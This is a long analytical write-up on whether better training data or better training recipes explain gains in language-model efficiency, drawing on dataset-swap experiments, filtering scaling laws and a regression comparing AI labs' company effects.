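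The Pile also did much worse than the older OpenWebText, and this result is more informative. The Pile combines 22 sources for variety, including medical papers, GitHub code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and a small model trained on only a few billion tokens sees less ordinary English when some of them come from patents. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, where the older corpus would run out of text. They also had to extrapolate the multipliers for the Pile and NeoX, which adds more error.

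Millidge suggested the Pile as the old dataset. If the comparison had started there, the gain from data would have been larger than 12.

### Data's share of the gain

Patel and Han's headline result is that data contributed 3.24 times as much to the efficiency gain as recipes did. They divided the data multiplier, 12.0, by the recipe multiplier, 3.7, but a ratio of multipliers doesn't compare contributions. If recipes hadn't improved at all, their multiplier would be 1, and the same division would make data's contribution only 12 times that of recipes, even though recipes had contributed nothing.

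Counted in doublings, data contributed 3.6 and recipes 1.9, so data's share would be 66%. Patel and Han published the multipliers in this part of the section but not the shares, which are calculated from their figures.

The 66% assumes that the two gains multiply to give the whole, and they don't. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, three times the joint gain of 15. A lab that adopted both improvements would have got much less than the separate results promised, so data's share depends on which improvement an analyst adds first:

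| Order | Data's multiplier | Recipe's multiplier | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, then recipe | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe, then data | 4.05 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Shapley average | 7.0 | 2.15 | 72% |

The factors in each row multiply to 15. The calculation assumes that 12.0 is the gain from the new corpus with the 2019 recipe, and that 3.7 is the gain from the new recipe with the 2019 corpus. If both gains were instead measured with the 2025 version of the other component, the results for the two orders would swap and the average would still be 72%.

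Noise affects the estimate less than the order in which data and recipe are swapped. Moving the data and recipe multipliers one standard deviation in opposite directions puts data's average share of the measured gain at 63% or 81%. So data accounts for more than half of the gain under nearly any interpretation, though the extra uncertainty about tuning could widen that range.

Patel and Han also write that the gains are mostly independent, meaning that a better recipe doesn't need a particular corpus to pay off, and vice versa. Their evidence is a separate grid of all 49 pairings at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with one seed each. They fitted

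score = mean + recipe effect + data effect

and this explained 88% of the variance in OLMES scores (R² = 0.88). The remaining 12% covers both interactions and noise.

An R² that high is compatible with a large overlap between the two gains. Relative to the old recipe on the old corpus, the gain is 3.58 doublings for the new corpus alone, 1.89 for the new recipe alone and 3.91 for both. A purely additive fit to the four pairings, with the baseline at 0, explains 94% of their variance, even though the joint gain is 1.6 doublings less than the sum of the separate gains. R² is high because the separate effects are large compared with the interaction. The interaction still matters for data's share of the joint gain, which is 52% if the corpus is swapped after the recipe and 92% if it is swapped first.

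The gains from data and recipe may overlap because the runs were small. With the new corpus alone, models match the 2019 pairing's best score using about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Many recipe changes mainly help with bigger runs, so at that size there may be little left for a better recipe to improve. If the two gains were fully independent, combining them would have cut the requirement to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is inside the range that Patel and Han tested, but the joint figure implies 6.7 × 10¹⁷.

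### Gains that the recipe multiplier leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on algorithms alone. Switching from the older type of network to the transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain they measured at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla study's finding that developers had been training models too large for the amount of text they used.

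Patel and Han's recipe multiplier includes neither of these gains. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so that gain came before their starting point. They also searched for the best balance of parameters and tokens in every pairing, which gave the 2019 recipe the benefit of a 2022 discovery. The 3.7 multiplier covers only the other recipe changes between 2019 and 2025. Counting the rebalancing as part of the recipe would reduce data's share, by an amount that depends on how badly balanced the older models were.

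Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that model research mattered little. As models and chip clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of model research has gone into preventing this. Examples include mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and FlashAttention, a faster way to run one of the transformer's central calculations. A compute multiplier compares two runs that both finish, so it can't measure the benefit of a large run that the older recipe would not have completed.

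These omissions help explain why the measured progress is so slow. A joint gain of 1.57 per year is far below the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Over six years, these rates compound to 15-fold and 729-fold gains, so Patel and Han reproduced about 40% of the trend, measured in doublings. Their own explanations are that some gains appear only in larger runs or with longer contexts, that their runs shared one old tokenizer, and that they ignored changes that make a trained model more efficient to run. Scores on easy multiple-choice questions may also depend on different improvements than loss does.

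If all of the missing 60% came from recipes, data's share of the threefold trend would be under a third. If it came from kinds of data that Patel and Han didn't test, recipes would be a minor contributor. The experiment gives a good estimate of data's share for small models on easy tests, but only a weak one for the whole history of the field.

### DataComp-LM and the corpora after it

DataComp-LM, a benchmark that a large group of academic and industry researchers released in 2024, is the earlier controlled test of data curation. Unlike most AI benchmarks, it fixes the model's recipe as well as the tests, and entrants compete by choosing the training text. They all start from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, which they can deduplicate, filter or mix however they like. They then use the standard recipe to train models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters and run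 them on 53 tests.

DataComp-LM tried many curation methods to build a baseline, and model-based filtering mattered most. Older filters relied on hand-written rules, such as dropping pages with too many symbols. In model-based filtering, a small classifier learns from examples to recognise good text and then scores every page. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), DataComp-LM's examples of good text were a set of instructions with answers and high-quality posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, holds about 3 trillion tokens, or roughly one in every 80 tokens in the pool.

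A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. MAP-Neo, previously the best model with openly available training data, scored 6.6 points lower despite being trained with more compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but its training used 6.6 times as much compute as the DCLM model's.

The Llama comparison suggests a multiplier of several times, but the two models also had different recipes. Llama 3 was trained far past the Chinchilla optimum, which takes extra compute but makes a small model better for its size. The benchmark's own comparisons are cleaner because they use the same recipe for every corpus, and there too DCLM-Baseline gave better results for the compute than older public corpora such as C4 and RedPajama. By the rule of thumb, the 7-billion-parameter run used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly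 10,000 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. Curation can therefore help at scales well beyond their experiment, though frontier runs are larger still.

Later corpora have mostly refined the filter. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu is a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier picked out as educational, according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025). Nvidia combined several classifiers to build Nemotron-CC in 2024 and had a language model rewrite some of the text. In Nvidia's test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC's best material scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

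Earlier developers had chosen the classifier's examples by judgement or asked a language model to grade pages. For UltraFineWeb, the 2025 corpus in Patel and Han's experiment, Wang, Fu and colleagues instead tested each candidate set by training on it. They took a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, trained it on another 10 billion with the candidate text making up 30% of the mix, and checked whether its benchmark scores improved. This took about 110 GPU-hours per candidate, compared with 1,200 to train a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

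The examples that passed included textbooks, instruction data, targeted crawls of good websites and educational text written by models. A classifier trained on them cut FineWeb to about a trillion English tokens. Adding the classifier's selections as new examples helped only once, but keeping only the text that several classifiers agreed on consistently improved results.

This kind of filtering takes little compute. Wang, Fu and colleagues estimate that classifying 15 trillion tokens takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs. The slower method, which uses a language model as the classifier, took about 6,000 GPU-hours, or a few minutes for a lab with 100,000 GPUs. Once somebody publishes a better filter, rivals can copy it without much compute, which limits how long a lead from filtering can last.

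The differences between modern public corpora are also small. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models whose training mix included one of three filtered web corpora. Average accuracy on science questions was 54.3% with RefinedWeb, 54.8% with DCLM and 55.1% with FineWeb-Edu. On commonsense questions the order changed, with DCLM at 51.5% and FineWeb-Edu last at 50.8%. The proportion of code in the mix had a bigger effect than the choice of web corpus. Two labs that use competent modern filters on the same crawl may therefore score similarly on tests like these, even though both are far ahead of any lab still using OpenWebText.

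Small differences are also hard to measure reliably. Ai2 ranked 25 corpora by training a 1-billion-parameter model on each, with three seeds per corpus. Runs that used much less compute predicted the ranking well on only two of the ten OLMES benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Easy (a set of school science questions).

### A corpus is better for some tests than for others

Some of the twelvefold gain from data in Patel and Han's experiment probably reflects a better match between UltraFineWeb and OLMES, the final measure. Wang, Fu and colleagues selected their examples for UltraFineWeb by benchmark results, and the benchmarks they discuss include HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, all of which are part of OLMES. The recipes lacked this advantage because people who design optimisers mostly aim for lower loss and stable training.

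Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, offer a way to think about this match. They separate two benefits of curation. Write ℰ(w) for a model's error on the target test when its developers choose the training data by some rule w. Curation gives *advancement* if it lowers the error that remains with unlimited data:

ℰ∞(w) < ℰ∞(baseline)

Data curation gives *acceleration* if the model reaches the same error with fewer examples. Acceleration is useful at a fixed budget, but the advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because the model trained on uncurated data eventually catches up.

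They prove that advancement is possible only when the uncurated training data differs from the target. If the two are the same, the ordinary training objective is already the target objective, and rearranging the data cannot improve on its best solution. Their rough test for a difference, which they call Δ, needs only one uncurated run. It compares the model's loss on the target with its loss on its own training text, then subtracts the same comparison for a reference model, because some text is harder to predict.

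One experiment trained models on SlimPajama, a cleaned public corpus with seven domains, and compared five methods for optimising the mixture with a plain equal split. The target also weighted the domains equally. The equal split had an average perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 19.71, and the best of the five methods averaged 19.66, a difference smaller than the error bars of about 0.15. A method called DoGE moved ability from one domain to another. It cut perplexity on Common Crawl text from 42.7 to 36.8, but raised it on GitHub code from 5.2 to 6.7 and ended up slightly worse overall.

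Any single multiplier for data calls for caution because it depends on the test used. Patel and Han compared corpora on a test that the older ones had no particular reason to fit, so there was a large mismatch to correct. They acknowledge that quite different kinds of data engineering would probably have helped on a coding test. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on such a test because it contains much more code.

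The best corpus can also change with the length of training. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu beat plain FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, about as many as Patel and Han used in their largest runs. After 380 billion tokens, FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA.

### What swaps between public corpora cannot measure

Nearly all the corpora in these experiments are selections from Common Crawl, so the experiments measure how much better people have become at selecting from shared text, not the value of adding to it. Work on collecting text continues in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) and *ReScraper* (2026), which deal with finding pages and extracting their text. A lab could also buy books, license a newspaper's archive or commission new material, but Patel and Han tested none of these.

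They also left out synthetic data as a separate method, though the UltraFineWeb classifier did learn partly from model-written text. The effect of that omission could be large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. How best to produce synthetic text is still an open question, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, generating models and source texts.

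These experiments also leave out post-training. Millidge describes labs paying doctors and PhD holders to write questions with worked reasoning, and building close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on. Testing a small pretrained model on easy multiple-choice questions could capture very little of the effect of that spending.

The biggest limitation for comparing labs is that all of the data was public. Any lab could download OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb for free, so the twelvefold gain need not have opened a gap between labs. Measuring a gap due to data would mean training one recipe on, say, OpenAI's corpus and then on Anthropic's, and neither company lets outsiders use its corpus.

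The experiment implies that a lab training on public data of last year's quality would lose the equivalent of a factor of about 1.51 in compute, if the yearly rate is right. A tenfold increase in compute is worth about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the loss comes to around 1.6 points. The average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. A full year's delay in adopting better public curation would therefore explain about a fifth of that gap, and a four-month delay, the actual lag between the two groups, about 7%. Both figures are rough because they combine multipliers from very small models with a conversion based on much larger ones. They also cover only curation that anyone can eventually copy, not text or expert work that a rival cannot get.

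## Checking whether small-scale results hold for the largest models

In Patel and Han's experiment, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, better data mattered more than better recipes, but the largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that the largest pretraining runs take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 million times as much. Outsiders can't afford to swap datasets at that size, so they can only measure how the gains from data and recipes change with size in smaller runs, and extrapolate.

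If the gains from data shrink as compute increases, or the gains from the training recipe grow, data will explain a smaller share of the gap between frontier models than it did in the small experiment. There are reasons to expect both, although the evidence is stronger for some kinds of data than for others.

### Why filtering should matter less in bigger runs

A small model has room for only so many patterns, and junk text uses up some of that room. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple model, a matrix of limited rank r, which means roughly that it has r slots for storing patterns. If the training data contains ρ patterns, the error of the best possible model, beyond unavoidable noise, is

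excess error = σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ)

Each σ² is the amount of error that learning one pattern removes. The values are sorted from largest to smallest, and patterns that occur more often have a larger σ². The model therefore learns the r patterns with the largest σ² and misses the rest. Suppose useful text and junk each contain one equally strong pattern, and junk makes up 80% of the data. A model with room for one pattern learns the junk pattern, so filtering the data helps enormously, while a model with room for two learns both and gains nothing from the filter. A real language model is much more complicated, and Mohri and colleagues offer the matrix as an explanation after the fact, not as proof.

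The other reason is that clean text runs out. Mohri and colleagues count 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered corpus from the DataComp-LM benchmark. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter needs about 41 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb for training compute, or about 11 passes over that corpus.

Most labs now train well past the Chinchilla ratio, because a lab trains a model once but pays to run it for every user. A smaller model trained for longer costs more to train than one at the Chinchilla ratio, but less to run. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, taken from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, the same run would need about 220 trillion tokens, or nearly 60 passes over DCLM-Baseline.

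Models learn less from text each time they repeat it. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and others, who found diminishing returns after about four passes. No lab would make 60 passes, since it can add code, books, other languages, newer crawls and synthetic text. But Patel and Han's models never had to repeat any text, so their experiment could not measure how much a strict filter hurts performance when it leaves too little text.

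Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied the same trade-off in models that learn from images paired with text. They sorted web data into pools by quality, then estimated how useful each pool was at first and how quickly its usefulness fell with repetition. A developer with enough compute to train on six pools' worth of data could go through the best pool six times or the best three pools twice each. The better choice depends on the compute budget, so no filter is best at every scale.

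### When no filter is the best filter

Mohri and colleagues tested the idea on language models. They looked for the lowest loss that a dataset could give at any model size and training length, rather than at a fixed compute budget. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which required a page to contain a few common English words, kept 50% of the text. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13%, and DCLM-Baseline's kept 2%. They measured the average loss on three other collections: ordinary English web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks.

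The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion tokens. In models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered text gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough passes over the data, and this happened sooner with larger models. Overall, the unfiltered text went from the worst of the six datasets at low compute to the best at high compute.

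Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added low-quality data by shuffling the words on each of a set of extra web pages. For the model with 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages eventually gave a lower loss than the original sample alone, except at the largest amount, when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without being misled by the word order.

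These samples are tiny compared with the whole crawl, and the crossover gets harder to reach as the sample grows. For a model with a billion parameters, the training needed for unfiltered text to beat RefinedWeb was:

| Size of the unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion |

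A sample 15 times larger took about 150 times as much training. Larger models need fewer passes over the data, so Mohri and colleagues fitted scaling laws in which the model grows along with the sample. One law fixed 600 tokens per parameter, and the other fixed the number of passes at four. Both fitted with R² above 0.99, and both predicted that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP.

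That is 2,000 times the frontier estimate of 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times the 10²⁹ FLOP that one forecast expects for the largest runs in 2030. So "the best data filter is no data filter" doesn't apply to today's largest models, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important whenever compute limits training. For current labs, their result implies only that the value of a filter probably falls as compute grows, and that the best filter may already be looser at the frontier than in a small experiment.

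The figure of 10³⁰ is also uncertain, partly because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample tested. The two scaling laws agree about compute, but the rule of thumb implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters at the crossover under one law and 170 trillion under the other. The samples also contain proportionally fewer duplicates than the full crawl, because two copies of a page rarely land in the same small random sample. Mohri and colleagues don't expect the difference in duplicates to change their conclusion. They also suggest that synthetic text could push the crossover further out by giving the filtered corpus more good tokens.

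Mohri and colleagues mostly measured loss, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, and a filter can improve one more than the other. UltraFineWeb's developers selected for benchmark performance, so its advantage on benchmarks may hold at larger scales than its advantage on loss. Mohri and colleagues didn't test that corpus.

Text that is wrong, rather than just useless, should do lasting damage at any scale. A model trained on many passages that say the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for passages related to questions in MMLU and had a language model grade them. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.8 passages per question that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. Supporting passages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in all four subjects they checked.

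### Twenty-three versions of one crawl

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 datasets from the same Common Crawl text, 14 by filtering it and 9 by having a language model rewrite some or all of it. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. For each dataset, they fitted the scaling law used in the standard study of algorithmic progress, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

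Better data could lower the coefficients A and B, which helps from the start, or raise the exponents α and β, which helps more as the model and dataset grow. Earlier work had found that changes in architecture mostly affect the coefficients. Ardalani and colleagues found that changes in data affect both. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Datasets with better exponents therefore tend to have worse coefficients, so a dataset that gives worse results in small runs may give better ones in large runs.

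The fitted curves frequently crossed, so rankings from small runs are often wrong at larger scale. Ardalani and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare datasets at or near the scale they intend to use. At the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. The ranking of filters also depended on the test text, since the fitted constants had rank correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 between test sets.

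From their fitted curves, they project that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, would cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well would cut it by a factor of 300. If these figures held for frontier models, the gain from better data would far exceed the twelvefold gain that Patel and Han found in six years of public corpora.

But the projected savings are hard to believe as they stand. Ardalani and colleagues say in the same passage that removing near-duplicates takes a tenth of the compute that removing exact duplicates does, which would make the total saving 1,000-fold instead of 300-fold. The runs on filtered data used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵, so the curves have to be extended to 20,000 times the compute of the largest run. The fitted floor E was between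 0.05 and 0.50 for the main filtered datasets, while other researchers who fitted similar formulas to web text put it between about 1.7 and 2. An error in the floor hardly matters within the range of the experiments but has a large effect on projections well beyond it. Ardalani and colleagues discuss this instability, and ways of reducing it, in an appendix.

Ardalani and colleagues, whose data had plenty of duplicates, also trained their models on each token only once. This is standard in such studies, but it means that a strictly filtered dataset never runs out, and running out is the main reason to expect filtering to matter less at scale. Mohri and colleagues did let text run out, but their data had few duplicates to remove. A lab near the frontier has to deal with both duplicates and limited text, and neither study shows how the two effects combine.

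Results for rewritten text were steadier. Mixing synthetic and natural text consistently beat using either alone, though the best proportion changed with compute. A lab that copies a rival's exact mixture may therefore not get the same benefit if its compute budget is different.

### Gaps in subject matter

Domain mix may behave differently from quality. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three corpora. The Common Pile contains only openly licensed and public-domain text, much of it academic and legal. The other two were DCLM-Baseline and the partly synthetic Nemotron-CC. Held and colleagues measured how a model's weakness in one subject, compared with another, changes as compute grows:

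G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two losses, F is training compute, γ is the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference in the rates of improvement. The gap closes if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive. The table shows how far each group of MMLU subjects trailed science and mathematics, at the smallest budget and then the largest.

| Corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects, including health and business |
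|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29%, then 5% or less | 16%, then 5% or less | 19%, then 5% or less |
| DCLM-Baseline | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then none | 8%, then none |

Every gap narrowed, regardless of the corpus, so differences in emphasis between two broad corpora may matter less in large models than in small ones. But the corpora did not fully converge. Humanities trailed science by 8 points more with the weakest humanities corpus than with the strongest, at both the small and large budgets. The weakest was the Common Pile at the small budget and DCLM-Baseline at the large one.

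Performance did not converge in the same way across regional varieties of English. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian English but grew by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian and 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lankan. Across ten regions, performance tended to improve faster for regions with more English speakers online when the test texts were collected (r was at least 0.82 for every corpus). More compute seems to compensate when a subject makes up little of the training data, but not when little text of that kind exists anywhere.

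*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which text about a particular domain was deliberately removed to stop models from learning it. The filtered models improved more slowly on that domain as compute grew, so their disadvantage increased with scale. An ordinary model could match them with an ever smaller fraction of their compute.

A lab without a good source of chip-design data, for example, may therefore fall further behind its rival in that area as both scale up, while a lab with a slightly worse web filter should see the gap shrink. But Held and colleagues measured gaps within each model, not between models trained on different corpora, so their results support these predictions only indirectly.

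### Algorithms that improve with scale

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵. An ablation at the smaller scale would show almost no benefit. Davidson adds that if a lab adopts such an algorithm early and then scales up, a measurement at the larger scale would count gains from the added compute as gains from the algorithm. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many of the past improvements that lowered pretraining loss were scale-dependent in this way.

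The clearest measured example is the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, in ablations that Gundlach and colleagues published in November 2025. In their fits, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM therefore needs a multiple of the transformer's compute to reach the same loss, and that multiple grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes the multiple 2.4 times larger.

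They also found that gains from algorithms overlap. They trained a transformer with four of its modern components replaced by older ones. The gains from the four modern components, measured separately, multiply to 3.4 times, but together the components gave a gain of 1.3 times. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the first version of the paper reported a total gain of 6.3 times, while the separate gains multiplied to 16.7. The revised version gives 7.9 and 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

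### What the leftover says about data

The first version of the paper accounted for 6,930 of the 22,000-fold gain that the standard study attributes to algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, which left a factor of 3.2 unexplained. The revised version accounts for 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5. Data could explain the remaining gap, but so could better tokenizers or many small innovations. Some readers attributed the gap to data, and a coauthor replied that the paper does not make that claim or try to explain improvements in capability more broadly.

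Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, because loss is a poor way to compare them. Using DataComp-LM's results, they noted that most common web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. DataComp-LM claimed a factor of 10 for its own corpus.

The leftover is also very sensitive to the extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, which by the rule of thumb takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. They extrapolated to a million times more compute, 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is their trend estimate for notable models in 2025. Even for the shorter projection to 2023, if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The low end would leave a factor of 45 for data and everything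 else, while at the high end algorithms would explain more than the whole factor of 22,000, leaving nothing. The main finding, that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, doesn't depend on this extrapolation, but any estimate of data's share made by subtracting the algorithmic gain does.

### Which way the small-scale estimate is biased

Patel and Han's recipes were all transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage has little bearing on how they compare. Their comparison depends on later changes to the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these changes as a group barely affected the rate of improvement, with an exponent of 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. They estimated that mixture-of-experts designs gave a gain of at most a factor of 2, but didn't test whether that gain grows with compute.

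Even the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would raise the modern recipe's advantage by a factor of about 2.2 between 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In Patel and Han's experiment, averaged over both orders of swapping, data contributed a factor of 7.0 and the recipe 2.15, so data accounted for 72% of the gain. If the recipe's factor grew by 2.2 and data's stayed the same, data's share would fall to about 55%. If data's factor also halved, because filtering matters less in larger models, the share would be about 45%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the exponents come from even smaller models with a different set of improvements, and nobody has measured how much data's factor shrinks.

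For filtering of public web text, the small experiment probably overstates data's share at the frontier. Most of the evidence supports this. Low-quality text harms larger models less, strict filters leave too little text for the largest runs, and some algorithms work better at larger scale while few are known to work worse. The size of the bias is much less certain, and it could be small. DataComp-LM found that good filtering still helped a lot at 10²³ FLOP, and unfiltered text appears to become the better choice only at thousands of times the compute of current runs.

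Filtering a shared crawl is the kind of advantage most likely to fade with scale, but scarce text in a particular domain may become more valuable as models grow. So may a private archive of clean text, because it lets a lab train for longer without repeating data. A lab with such data could have a larger advantage at the frontier than Patel and Han's experiment suggests.

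## Comparing labs by regression across published models

Outsiders can't train on OpenAI's private data, but they can test the models that OpenAI trained on it. With enough tested models from enough labs, a regression can estimate how far each lab's models score above or below what their compute and release date predict. This difference is called the company effect. Unlike the dataset swaps, this method uses frontier-size models and includes the private data used to train them. However, nobody controlled how those models differed.

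*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), from MIT, is the fullest study of this kind. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public scoreboard for open-weight models that closed in March 2025. The main test is MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, with scores corrected for guessing.

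### The equation

For each model, Mertens and colleagues fit

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. It is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. Scores flatten out as they approach 0% or 100%, and this transformation straightens the curve, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. The terms on the right are:

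- β₀, a constant.
- β × log₁₀(c), the effect of training compute c, which is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds.
- δ, shared progress. It takes one value for each of three release periods, and every lab in a period gets the same value.
- ν, the company effect. Ten major developers have one each: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01-AI and Nvidia. Everyone else falls into a small, medium or large group, and the small group is the baseline.
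- ε, whatever is left over for the individual model.

The equation explains 53% of the variation in log-odds across the 809 models. Mertens and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the explained variation among the terms. Compute explains 32% of the variation in the full sample and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Company effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% is specific to individual models.

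These percentages describe the spread of scores across the whole sample, not the gap between any two labs. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, and a range that wide was bound to make compute explain much of the variation in scores. The gap between two labs with similar compute budgets could come almost entirely from their company effects, even though compute explains more than company does across the sample.

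### From coefficients to multipliers

A company effect in log-odds is hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues convert it to a compute multiplier. The multiplier M is the factor by which a small developer would have to increase its compute to get the same boost:

β × log₁₀(M) = ν, so M = 10^(ν/β)

For Microsoft, ν is 1.407. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10 to the power 1.78 is about 60. Microsoft's models therefore score as well as a small developer's models trained with about 60 times as much compute. The same calculation gives about 10 for OpenAI (10^(0.805/0.789)) and about 9 for Anthropic (10^(0.740/0.789)).

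The rough 95% intervals below extend 1.96 published standard errors on either side of each coefficient, with β held at 0.789.

| Developer | Company effect | Standard error | Multiplier | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 | 37–99 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
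| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 | 0.6–8 |

The intervals for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI run from a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to several hundred times that efficiency, so the study can't show that any of the three is more efficient than a small developer, or rank them against each other. OpenAI's estimated lead over Anthropic is 0.065 in log-odds, or a factor of 1.2 in compute, and the standard error for each lab is about ten times that lead.

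A strict comparison of two labs requires the error on the difference between their company effects, which the published results don't include. That error is probably smaller than the errors on the individual effects. The frontier labs' models use far more compute than the small developers' models, so their company effects depend heavily on the slope β, which has a standard error of 0.192. If a lab's models used 3.5 orders of magnitude more compute than the baseline, changing the slope by one standard error would move the lab's company effect by 0.67, nearly as much as the error reported for OpenAI. But an error in the slope would shift the OpenAI and Anthropic effects in the same direction, so much of it would cancel when comparing them.

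A separate fit to the 61 larger models from major developers partly avoids this problem because it leaves out the small developers. In that fit, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 0.114 and xAI leads Anthropic by 0.218. Both gaps are smaller than the three labs' standard errors, which are between 0.28 and 0.35, so the leading labs still look about the same.

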